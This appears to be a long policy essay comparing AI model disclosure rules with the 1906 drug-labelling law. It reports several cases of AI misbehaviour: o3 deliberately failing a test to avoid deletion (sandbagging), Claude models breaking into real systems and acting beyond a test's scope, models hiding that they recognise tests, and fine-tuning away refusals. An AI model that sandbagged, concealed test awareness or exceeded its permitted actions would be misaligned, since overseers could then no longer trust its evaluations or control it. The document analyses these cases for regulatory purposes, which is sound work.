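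Fine-tuning can change how hazardous a model is with little time or computing power. OpenAI needed only about two weeks to make GPT-6.2 Astra refuse every request in SecureBio's DNA-ordering test. Someone with the weights of a similar model could presumably lower its refusal rate instead, without a data center.

### When a modified model needs new documents

California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model but does not define the term. Large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial, so a company could reasonably conclude that adding a browser tool does not modify the model.

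The duty also applies only to frontier developers, so it does not cover a person who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it on a few rented machines. A distilled model counts as a new model, and its developer must report only if training that model takes more than the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek R1 would have been far below that threshold whatever training data its developer had used.

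Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One sign of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a standard threshold instead.

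| What the modifier knows | Calculation | Modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|---|
| The original took 5 × 10^25 operations | 5 × 10^25 ÷ 3 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Original figure unknown; model has systemic risk | 10^25 ÷ 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Original figure unknown; any other general-purpose model | 10^23 ÷ 3 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

Suppose a small firm uses 5 × 10^21 operations to train the model in the top row to stop refusing questions about viruses. That is one ten-thousandth of the original training, and the firm would have to use more than 3,000 times as much to reach the threshold. If it did not know the original figure, its threshold would be one-fifth as high. A developer that publishes the figure therefore raises the threshold for firms that modify its model.

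A modifier that crosses the computing threshold has to document only its modification, but if the model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the heavier duties. The Commission is right to ask what changed in the model. But computing power is a poor way to measure that, because removing refusals, the change that matters most, is among the changes that need the least of it.

European rules are stricter when the original provider changes the model. The guidelines treat the provider's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider must keep its documentation current. Companies that signed the Code of Practice must also update their Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially. The Code's examples of what can cause this include further training, new tools and more computing power when the model runs. If the company makes the change deliberately, it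 must update the report before releasing the changed model. The Code therefore covers the browser that SB 53 may miss, but the report goes to the AI Office, not the public.

Updates can be hard for outsiders to follow even when a company publishes them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the card's section on alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it) as a "delta", a change from an earlier assessment. This is efficient for specialists, but a new customer also has to find the earlier document. A drug buyer in 1907 could understand the current label without seeing the previous year's.

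### Descent or resemblance

A law could define a derivative model by descent, as any model made from the original's weights or trained on its outputs. It could instead define one by resemblance, as any model close enough to the original, however it was made. The 1909 test used resemblance, since "theoretical substitution" did not depend on the factory's actual recipe.

Descent is easy to state and, for fine-tuned models, usually easy to establish, because a firm that downloads a model knows which one it downloaded. McKenna's point that makers know what they sell therefore applies well to fine-tuning, but less well to distillation. The web now contains a great deal of text written by AI models, and a developer that trains on it may not know which models' outputs it has used, or may know and prefer not to admit it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports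 that the requests Claude Fable 5 passed to a weaker model included some related to distillation, so Anthropic evidently expected people to try to distill it.

A rule based on resemblance would cover a copy whatever its history, but resemblance is harder to judge in models than in drugs. Chemists had a shared theory that let them compare the structures of two molecules and infer similar effects. Nobody can do this reliably with two sets of weights. Two models that different companies trained separately may behave almost identically but have no visible similarity inside. Regulators would therefore have to run both models on the same tests and compare what they do.

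The EU Code already has a rule of this kind, though it allows signatories to evaluate a model less thoroughly. They may do so if, on relevant quick benchmarks, the model scores no higher than an older one that was assessed as safe, and if it has no known difference likely to raise the risk.

Once someone has tested the new model directly, however, the derivative clause adds little. Congress needed the clause because section 8 listed ingredients, which chemists could alter. If an AI list names capabilities, a fine-tuned or distilled model that can still help build a pathogen falls under the entry for pathogens, whatever model it came from.

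Knowing a modified model's parent is still useful before anyone has run the tests. A reasonable rule would apply the parent's entries to the modified model until its maker tests it and publishes different ones. The maker would also have to name the parent, as Regulation 28 required, so a small firm could comply at almost no cost by writing "fine-tuned from" and the name of the original. The phenacetin figures suggest that inherited entries aren't enough, because a fine-tuned model may be less dangerous than its parent in one field and more dangerous in another. A firm that has trained a model specifically on virology should have to test it in that field.

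### Fable and Mythos

Two products can differ without anyone altering the model. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). As with the earlier pairs, Fable is the version with strong safeguards for general use. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which costs the same.

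The descent and resemblance tests are no help here, since the two share everything except their safeguards and their customers. The card that Anthropic published in September for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, handles this by describing them as "two configurations" and stating in each section which one it tested. A short label drawn from that card might look like this:

| | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
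|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons: what the model can do | Could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon | Same |
| Safeguards on biology | Block certain high-risk tasks | Relaxed for vetted life-science users |
| Finding flaws in source code | Allowed | Allowed |
| Who can use it | Anyone | Vetted people and organizations; Enterprise customers indirectly, through a code scanner |

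Only the weapons entry is about the model; the rest are about the products. The code scanner, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.1, which makes it a "preparation" in the language of section 8. It is open to every business with an Enterprise account, so the same weights reach customers in at least three forms.

Even this card is not quite consistent about what Mythos is. In its summary, Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards", but in a later passage it has none. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards for testing. On a test of AI-run influence campaigns, that version scored in the range of one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation, though Anthropic called the result inconclusive. A rule that required figures for "the model" would have to specify which version, and the helpful-only one is the obvious choice.

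A disclosure that covered only the model would mislead ordinary customers. When Fable 5 returned to the market in July, users complained that it had become less capable. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the weights had not changed and that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. With the 5.1 pair, Anthropic published both products' results side by side. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on a test of command-line work because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

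paddo also points out that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack on the product ran on the weaker model that takes over when the filters trigger. A buyer of Fable is therefore buying two models and a switch between them, and a label for the product should cover all of it.

A disclosure that covered only the product would have the opposite fault, because safeguards can change overnight. Fable 5.1, for instance, lets every customer look for vulnerabilities in source code, and Anthropic could widen or narrow that permission without any new training. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced the first pair of models, warned that without safeguards Fable 5's abilities in areas like cybersecurity could be misused "to cause serious damage". That warning describes the model and shows the public how much depends on the filters.

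Each set of weights should probably have one statement, which the developer attaches to every product that uses those weights, and each product should have a shorter statement of what it blocks and who can get it. A company that built a homework tutor on Fable would name the model and link to its statement, much as Regulation 28 required drug makers to name the parent drug. The developer would have to run the dangerous-capability tests only once.

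### When the weights get out

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the difference between model and product mostly disappears. People who download the weights don't get the filters that run on the company's servers, and they can train away the refusals that the company trained into the model. The useful figure for an open-weight release is therefore the model's capability without safeguards, together with an estimate of what a modest amount of fine-tuning would add. A refusal rate is still worth reporting for people who plan to use the model unmodified, as long as nobody mistakes it for a limit on what others can do.

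The developer also can't recall a released model. FDA's inspectors used order slips to track down Elixir Sulfanilamide, but no similar records show who has copies of a model, and anyone with a copy can make more. If the developer discovers a new hazard after release, it can correct its web page, but many people who have the model will never see the correction.

Theft has the same effect without the developer's consent. A thief who copied the weights behind Fable 5.2 would also have Mythos 5.2, because both use the same weights. SB 53 treats stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The EU Code requires signatories to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days. The public would not learn what the stolen model can do through either rule. A published statement about the model itself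 would already give outsiders this information. If the only published statement described Fable with its filters on, they would have to learn the rest after the theft, from a company with good reasons to play it down.

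## Claims that a hazard is absent

The 1906 Act banned label statements that were "false or misleading in any particular," so a maker could not falsely claim that a drug contained morphine or that it was free of it. Antikamnia's claim of "no acetanilid" was harder to judge because it was literally true. Overstating a drug's strength could also be an offense, since section 7 treated a drug as adulterated if it was weaker than its seller claimed.

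Honest mistakes were no excuse for misbranding. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes observed in 1911 that a drug could be misbranded "without any conscious fraud at all". District Judge Rose likewise held that intent to mislead did not matter in a case about Chloro-Naptholeum, a product covered by the related Insecticide Act. The government charged that the name falsely implied that chlorine or a chlorine compound was an essential ingredient, and the owner admitted that the product contained neither.

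### Two headache remedies

*The Medical Messiahs* (Young 1967) begins with the first trial under the Act, which concerned a headache remedy called Cuforhedake Brane-Fude (a phonetic spelling of "cure for headache, brain food"). Its maker, the Washington druggist Robert N. Harper, labeled it harmless and put its alcohol content at 30 percent, but government chemists found about 24 percent. Overstating the amount of a listed substance can hardly have hurt anyone, but the figure was still false. Prosecutors also objected to "harmless", since the remedy contained acetanilid, and to the claim that it fed the brain.

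The court convicted Harper in 1908 and fined him $700. A medical journal's news column, *Carnegie Honor for a Physician* (1908), called it the first recorded conviction under the Act. According to the column, newspapers reported that President Roosevelt had told the prosecutor to press for prison because a fine would matter little to a man of Harper's means.

In a smaller case, an accurate declaration did not excuse a false reassurance next to it. *A "Harmless Remedy for Headache, Sleeplessness, Etc.," Found to Contain Harmful Drug* (1913) reports that James Vanatta of Indianapolis sold a powder called Celery-Visce as a "harmless and speedy remedy", on a label that also declared "less than four per cent" acetphenetidin. The Department of Agriculture considered the two statements inconsistent. Vanatta pleaded guilty and paid $25 and costs, so no court had to decide whether "harmless" was a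 statement of fact or an opinion. An AI developer could make the same mistake by calling a model safe on the first page of a system card and reporting a hazardous test result deep inside it.

### Promises of a cure

The Supreme Court had already limited the clause by distinguishing fact from opinion. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the government prosecuted the seller of "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer", alleging that he knew the tablets were worthless. Holmes, writing for the majority, held that this was not misbranding because the clause covered only false statements about a drug's identity, possibly including its strength, quality and purity.

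Holmes reasoned that the specific kinds of misbranding in section 8, such as imitation and substituted contents, all concerned what was in the package. Congress had left decisions about misbranding to the Bureau of Chemistry, which he thought made sense for ingredients but hardly for medical effects. He also found it natural to make sellers bear the risk of being wrong about their own goods, but much less natural to punish them for "mistaken praise". He doubted that Congress had meant to set standards "in regions where opinions are far apart".

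The medicine trade made a cruder version of this argument before the Act passed. According to American Heritage's *Doctor Wiley and His Poison Squad*, the makers' association asked why a government that judged the therapeutic value of drugs should not also exclude theological books that the government's chief chemist, Harvey Wiley, found misleading.

Justice Charles Evans Hughes dissented, joined by two colleagues. He agreed that the Act did not cover opinions, but argued that some claims are false under any medical theory, such as calling inert tablets a cancer cure. In nearly thirty earlier cases, makers accused of such claims had pleaded guilty or not defended their goods. Hughes's reading fits the Act's words "in any particular" better, though Holmes reasonably objected to having chemists rule on medicine.

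In 1912 Congress passed the Sherley Amendment, which banned "false and fraudulent" claims of curative effect on drug labels. Young describes the amendment as "ambiguous help from Congress". The government had to prove both that a claim was false and that the maker had intended to deceive, so a maker who sincerely believed in a useless cure could escape liability.

Denying an ingredient was still closer to stating a fact. Holmes allowed that a label might exclude certain substances so plainly that it in effect stated what the package did not contain, and that the Act might cover such a statement. For AI, "the model failed this task in all 300 attempts" is a similar statement of fact. But "the model cannot help a terrorist" is partly a prediction, and the evidence for it is much weaker than a chemist's evidence that a syrup contains no morphine.

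### What a failed test rules out

A chemist can check a test for morphine by adding a known trace of the drug to a clean sample and seeing whether the test detects it. The smallest amount the test reliably detects is its detection limit. A result of "no morphine found" in a syrup then means that any morphine present is below that limit.

AI testers can sometimes estimate how much their detection methods miss. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to detect models cheating on tests, then estimated how many cases it missed by running it on ones that staff had already identified by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

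A first search for a hazard can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic had overlooked. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

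The four known incidents were a little like the chemist's added trace, because the scan should have found them and did. But a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6 percent of the time. At 95 percent confidence, finding all four shows only that the scan catches at least 47 percent of such incidents, and that assumes the known ones were no easier to find than the others.

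For a dangerous capability, testers usually have no known trace to add. They try to get the model to complete a task, and it fails. Suppose they make 300 attempts without a single success. Let *p* be the model's chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells us nothing about the next, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. To find the highest *p* that is still compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence, set that chance to 5 percent:

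- (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05
- *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1 percent

The true success rate could be zero, but a rate of 1 percent would still produce 300 straight failures in testing about one time in twenty. At that rate, 100,000 attempts by users would produce about 1,000 successes. When every test attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives an approximate 95 percent upper confidence limit on the success rate.

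| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still possible (95% confidence) | Successes this would allow in 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 9,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | About 1 |

To reduce the allowance to one success, testers need about three failed attempts for every attempt they expect from users. That is hardly practical for a popular model, especially if each attempt takes an expert hours.

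### Why real tests show less

The calculation is generous to the developer because real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten methods, each repeated 30 times, and that a method either works or doesn't. The testers have then made only ten useful attempts, and up to 26 percent of methods could still work. A single fault can also spoil every attempt. AISI describes a hacking test that an accidental error had made impossible to solve, so any model's failure on it would have shown nothing about the model's skill. (The model tried so hard to cheat that it set off a security alert.)

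The 1 percent limit also applies only to users who behave like the testers. Once someone finds a method that works, they can post it online, and the success rate for everyone who copies it may be close to 100 percent.

Small tests can miss even common behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. At that rate, a laboratory that stopped after five runs would have had about a 31 percent chance of seeing no such actions.

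### Models that recognize a test

Unlike morphine, an AI model might behave differently in a laboratory. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research. They gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test along with a hidden note stating that developers would delete models with high scores. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing set, which researchers call sandbagging.

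Models often recognize tests without mentioning it. O'Brien cites AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer tests and disclosed its awareness more often. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested and did not always express it.

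In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. Anthropic tries to measure a model's awareness of being tested by examining what happens inside the model. By its count, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a substantive choice, in 43 percent of transcripts from an automated audit of its behavior, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

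cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, in either direction or size. This is a serious gap for any claim of absence. If a model acts differently when it recognizes a test, 300 failures put a limit on its success rate in tests and none on its success rate elsewhere. AISI accepted this limit after testing whether recent Claude models would undermine safety work, writing that it could not rule out an effect of awareness on the results.

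A positive finding is less vulnerable. If a model suspects a test and builds a working attack anyway, it plainly has the skill.

### "Cannot rule out"

Developers have responded to this uncertainty with precautionary classifications. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. Its tests had ruled out the danger for earlier models, but it could not confidently rule it out for Opus 4.

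Readers easily mistake a precaution for evidence of a hazard. Intelligibberish's *AI Systems Now Hide Dangerous Capabilities During Testing* (2026) correctly reports that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models could help novices with biological weapons. It then adds, "The safeguards exist because the danger is real," but the tests had not shown that the danger was real.

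By September 2026, Anthropic was stating outright that Mythos 5.1 could give this kind of help with known weapons. Its uncertainty now concerned a higher threshold, CB-2, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of this threshold, and kept the same biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

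Anthropic reached a similar conclusion for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model to produce research reports, none of which scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that the company has not explained what score would have changed it. Without that threshold, readers can't tell how close the model came to it.

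Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research because it scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test. This argument takes little work and is reasonable if the stronger model is itself below the threshold, though a weaker model could still be better at something the tests leave out. METR (2026), an outside testing group, wrote that it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. That wording would be unusual on a drug label, but it is more informative than a flat "no".

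According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on whether a threshold is ruled in or out and more on overall risk. This may well lead to better decisions about safeguards, but it provides less of the yes-or-no information that a label needs.

### California's ban on false statements

SB 53 has a clause similar to the 1906 law's ban on false or misleading labels. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

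Suppose a company writes that its model "cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon", and outsiders later show that it can. The exception would probably protect the company if specialists had tested the model thoroughly with its safeguards off. If the company had instead tried twenty questions on the public version and the filters had blocked them all, it might sincerely have believed the statement. But the exception also requires the statement to be reasonable, and twenty blocked questions are weak evidence that the model cannot help.

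The claim "We found no evidence that the model can help" is harder to judge. It would be literally true if the developer had asked the model only twenty questions and found nothing. But most readers would assume that the developer had tested the model thoroughly, so a court could call the claim misleading. The developer's safest course is to report how many attempts it made and under what conditions.

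SB 53's standard falls between the two that drug makers faced. A false statement about ingredients was misbranding even if the maker made an honest mistake, whereas after 1912 the government had to prove fraud to punish a false promise of a cure. California excuses an honest mistake only if it was also reasonable. This is a fair rule for claims that a hazard is absent, because no amount of testing can make them certain. The stricter 1906 rule on ingredients could apply to reports of the tests themselves, since a company can check its own records to see whether it made 300 attempts or 30.

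The ban's main weakness is that it covers only catastrophic risk, so it would probably not apply to a company that falsely claimed its agents never used passwords they were not given, though consumer protection law might.

### Danger as advertising

Few drug makers wanted customers to think their medicine was poisonous. AI developers have more mixed motives, because a model that can break into any computer sounds like a powerful product. The essay *against credulous ai hype* argues that readers should treat model releases and their documentation as advertising aimed at customers and investors.

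Anthropic faced this suspicion in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public as too dangerous. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a skeptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that many security professionals considered the wider alarm exaggerated. AI tools were already finding more flaws than organizations could fix.

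OpenAI set a precedent in 2019 when it delayed the full release of GPT-2, which proved harmless. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz defends that delay as reasonable at the time but thinks Anthropic's case is different because Anthropic was responding to a specific ability to attack software.

Independent evidence mostly supported Anthropic. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found the model more capable than earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and put it roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, mainly at building attacks from known flaws. There was weaker evidence that it was much better at *finding* flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organizations rose sharply, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might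 have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Later events supported the core of the warning. Mythos 5's actions during AISI's test, and the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records, showed that Claude models could act against real systems outside a laboratory. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) quoted a Mozilla engineer who said the newest version got roughly twice its predecessor's results at finding flaws. Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available, so the prediction that doing so would have caused chaos remains untested.

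SB 53's ban covers exaggerating a hazard as well as denying one, though a cautious developer could usually rely on the good-faith exception. Exaggeration is also easier to expose than denial, as long as outsiders get access to the model. A developer that claims its model can break into a browser can give independent testers one working attack to run, but no single demonstration can show that a model lacks that ability.

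### Wording for a label

A label could avoid "absent" altogether and use three other entries:

| Entry | What the developer needs | What a reader can conclude | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | A verified success | The model can do this under the stated conditions, and perhaps more | The success came from a leaked answer or a faulty test |
| Not found under stated tests | A record of the attempts, methods and version tested | The success rate is probably below some limit for similar attempts | The developer left out a success or misdescribed the tests |
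| Not tested | Nothing | Nothing | The developer had run a relevant test |

One model may need different entries for closely related hazards. The journalist Tom Quinn reports that AISI found Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks but could not determine whether it could attack well-defended ones. A label could mark attacks on vulnerable networks "present" and attacks on well-defended ones "not tested". A single entry for "cyberattacks" would be misleading whether it was marked "present" or "not tested".

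A "not found" entry would need to give the best result as well as the number of failures. Suppose a dangerous task has nine steps. One model fails at the first step in all 300 attempts, and another reaches the ninth step several times before failing. Both have a success rate of zero, but the second may need only slightly better tools to succeed. The same line could include a precautionary classification like the one for Opus 4, labeled as the developer's conclusion, next to the results that prompted it.

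"Not tested" is sometimes the only honest entry. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that after the incident with Mythos 5, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. But the entry also takes no work, and a developer that feared a test's result could leave it on the label for years. A law that allowed the entry would have to specify which tests a developer must run before release.

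## Testing, knowledge and enforcement

If a law requires developers to run particular tests, someone also needs to check the results they report. Under the 1906 Act, government chemists could check a drug's label without the maker's help because inspectors could collect the drug from a shop.

### A bottle goes to court

Suppose a firm in Ohio shipped a cough syrup to a druggist in Indiana and left the morphine off the label. Hayes and Ruff, in *The Administration of the Federal Food and Drugs Act*, describe how the government handled such cases by the early 1930s. An inspector collected three specimens and proof that the syrup had crossed a state line, because otherwise the federal government had no case. The firm could ask for one of the specimens and have its own chemist check the government's result.

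Section 4 of the Act assigned the analysis to the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry. In 1927 the bureau's enforcement work passed to a separate agency, which later became the FDA. If the chemists found undeclared morphine, the Secretary of Agriculture had to notify whoever had supplied the sample and offer a hearing, where mistakes in the sampling or analysis could be pointed out. Attendance was voluntary, and an accused firm could reply by letter or not at all. If the case still looked sound, the Secretary sent the facts and a sworn copy of the analysis to the federal district attorney, whom section 5 required to start proceedings "without delay". State health officers could also take evidence directly to the district attorney. After the court ruled, the department published a notice of the judgment.

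Cases moved through the department more slowly than one would expect from the statute. At least six officials reviewed a case before it reached a court, and Harvey Wiley, who had run the Bureau until 1912, complained about the red tape.

According to FDA, the Act allowed the government to get an illegal product off the market only through criminal prosecution or seizure. In a seizure under section 10, the government sued the goods. A court could order their destruction or sale, or return them to an owner who paid the costs and posted a bond promising not to sell them illegally. The government could seize goods without a prior hearing and didn't have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. But the department used seizure only for serious violations, and it seldom took enough stock to hurt the manufacturer.

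### Fines as a license fee

Under section 2, a firm that shipped a misbranded drug across a state line faced a fine of up to $200 for a first offense. Later offenses carried a fine of up to $300, up to a year in prison, or both. Section 1 set higher penalties for manufacturing such a drug in the District of Columbia or the Territories, beginning with a fine of up to $500, up to a year in prison, or both for a first offense.

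Courts rarely imposed the maximum. From 1907 to mid-1931 the average fine in successful prosecutions was less than $66, and Hayes and Ruff found only two jail sentences. In 1931 the agency complained that some firms paid each time it caught them and treated the fines as "a license fee for doing an illegitimate business".

Low fines also made the cases harder to win. A prosecutor might need several expert witnesses to secure a $200 fine, and prosecutors and judges tended to treat such cases as minor. Juries could be sympathetic to local firms. In one batch of notices from March 1933, three of 44 prosecutions went to a jury, and all three ended in acquittal. A Buffalo jury cleared a company's canned cherries, then told the judge in writing that the company's managers had been grossly careless. The jurors explained that local farmers owned much of the company's stock and would suffer if it got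 into trouble.

Publicity put some pressure on makers that fines could not. The department had published 59,900 notices of judgment by April 1933. General newspapers seldom mentioned them, but trade journals did, and wholesalers were reluctant to stock goods that the government might seize. That reluctance had no effect on makers that sold through their own channels.

The agency could also examine only a small fraction of the products it regulated. It estimated that testing every interstate shipment of flour and butter alone would cost more than its annual budget. It therefore chose a few kinds of product to examine each year and usually warned first-time offenders before going to court.

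### The guaranty

The druggist in Indiana probably had no idea what was in the syrup, but he could still face prosecution for reselling it in its original package. Section 9 protected a dealer who could produce a signed guaranty from the maker or wholesaler who had sold him the goods, stating that they were not adulterated or misbranded. The signer took on the penalties that the dealer would have faced. This moved responsibility toward the firm that could most easily find out what was in the bottle.

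Makers soon began using the guaranty in advertising. Some presented the Act as an unofficial federal endorsement, according to the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy (AIHP). An advertisement for Dr. J. O. Lambert's Syrup of Pine Tar called it "guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act". A reader could easily conclude that the government had tested and approved the syrup, but the guaranty was only the seller's own promise that the product was legal.

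Companies that build products on other companies' models are in much the same position as the druggist. The maker of a homework tutor can't run virology tests on the model inside it. An AI law could hold the developer responsible for errors in its signed statement and protect companies that pass the statement on. Section 9 accepted guaranties only from parties living in the United States. Under a similar condition, the first American company to offer a foreign open-weight model would be responsible for it, even though that company might know little more about the model than its customers do.

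The advertising problem would return too. A developer could truthfully advertise an AI model as "Tested by the UK government" even if the results were alarming. A disclosure law should forbid developers from presenting a test or a filed report as official approval.

### When the agency had something to offer

In *How do Regulators Regulate?*, a study of the years from 1907 to 1938, Law (2006) argues that the agency had little power to deter violations. It could enforce the Act effectively only where it had something to offer firms that complied, such as certifying their quality or helping them improve it. Law gives an example in a separate overview of food and drug regulation: from 1934, shrimp canned under the agency's supervision carried a stamp to show it. Unlike the pine tar syrup's guaranty, the stamp was a real government endorsement, backed by inspectors who had watched the work.

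Patent medicine makers had little to gain from such help. Law and Libecap conclude that the government never successfully regulated their industry, though its products had done much to create demand for the law. Many firms were fly-by-night operations, and after 1912 the government had to prove fraud to punish a false promise of a cure. It didn't have to prove fraud for the substances that section 8 required labels to declare, so enforcement probably worked better for those declarations, which an AI label would copy, than for medical claims.

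Honest firms may also want strict enforcement. Judge Rose argued in *United States v. Two Cases of Chloro-Naptholeum Disinfectant* (1914) that an honest manufacturer benefits when the law forces competitors to be candid.

AI testers, too, can help developers by finding faults. After SecureBio reported that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever refused dangerous requests, OpenAI fixed it. But a developer that wants this help may still not want the public to read about a capability it can't remove. Law's findings suggest that cooperation alone will work least well in those cases.

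### The word "known"

Under Section 8, a product containing undeclared opium was misbranded even if its maker didn't know that a supplier's extract contained the drug. This rule was tolerable because the maker could find out by paying a chemist for a routine analysis. Requiring AI developers to disclose only *known* dangerous capabilities would be a narrower duty, though it sounds fair because nobody can report what they haven't found.

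The same strict rule would be harsh on AI developers, because a user might discover a new capability two years after release with tools that didn't exist when the developer ran its tests. But a law that covered only the capabilities developers know about would give them a reason not to test for others.

Some invented figures show how strong that reason could be. Say a thorough biology test costs $2 million and has a 30 percent chance of finding a dangerous capability. Disclosing the capability would cost the developer $50 million in lost sales and extra safeguards. On average:

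- Testing costs $2 million + 0.3 × $50 million = $17 million.
- Not testing costs nothing, because the developer has nothing to disclose.

Real developers have other reasons to test, such as knowing what they are selling and avoiding a disaster they would be blamed for. The largest already test more than American law requires. The more likely problem is that a developer will stop after two elicitation methods when it could have tried ten, or will avoid testing in fields where it expects bad results.

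The word "known" also leaves open who in the company has to know. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four break-ins by Claude models, so the company had evidence that no one there had yet recognized. Section 12 of the 1906 Act treated anything an employee did or failed to do on the job as the company's own act or failure. An AI law could adapt this by treating a company as knowing whatever its staff have seen and whatever a reasonable search of its test records would show.

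### Three remedies

Lawmakers could make developers liable for what a reasonable test would have found. In the example above, assume that outsiders eventually discover half of the capabilities that developers miss by not testing. A developer that skipped the test and got caught would pay a fine as well as the $50 million. With a fine of $1 million, skipping the test would cost 0.3 × 0.5 × $51 million, or about $7.7 million on average, which is still less than the $17 million for testing. Testing would be cheaper only if the fine exceeded about $63 million.

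This remedy covers how well a test was done as well as whether it was done, but a court would have to decide what was reasonable, perhaps with a jury no better prepared than the one in Buffalo. It has also met political resistance. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost liability provisions before it became law and that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill.

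A duty to test needs much smaller fines. A regulator can see at once that a required result is missing, whether or not the model is dangerous, and can order the developer to run the test. The developer then pays the $17 million anyway, plus the fine, so it gains nothing by waiting. The EU's AI Act imposes such a duty by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. California requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so they must run only the tests they have committed to there. The weakness of any such duty is that a developer can run the required test badly.

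When outsiders test a model, the developer no longer decides how hard to look for dangerous capabilities. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which laid the groundwork for SB 53, recommended independent verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation quote its warning that "transparency alone is insufficient". The report gave the example of tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the evidence. But outside testers need money and access, and may have less of both than the developer's own staff.

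The remedies work better together. A statute could require a minimum set of tests, let outsiders repeat some of them, and keep developers liable for ignoring an obvious hazard that the required tests don't cover.

### Who can check a developer's statement

Anyone can pay to use a released model, much as an inspector could buy a bottle of syrup. But the public version has safeguards, and outsiders usually need the developer's permission to test the model without them. Open-weight models are the exception, since a tester can download one and test it as thoroughly as time and computing power allow.

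| Who checks | Access | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models, sometimes before release, by agreement with developers | Can publish findings; can't compel access or stop a release | A developer can refuse or restrict access |
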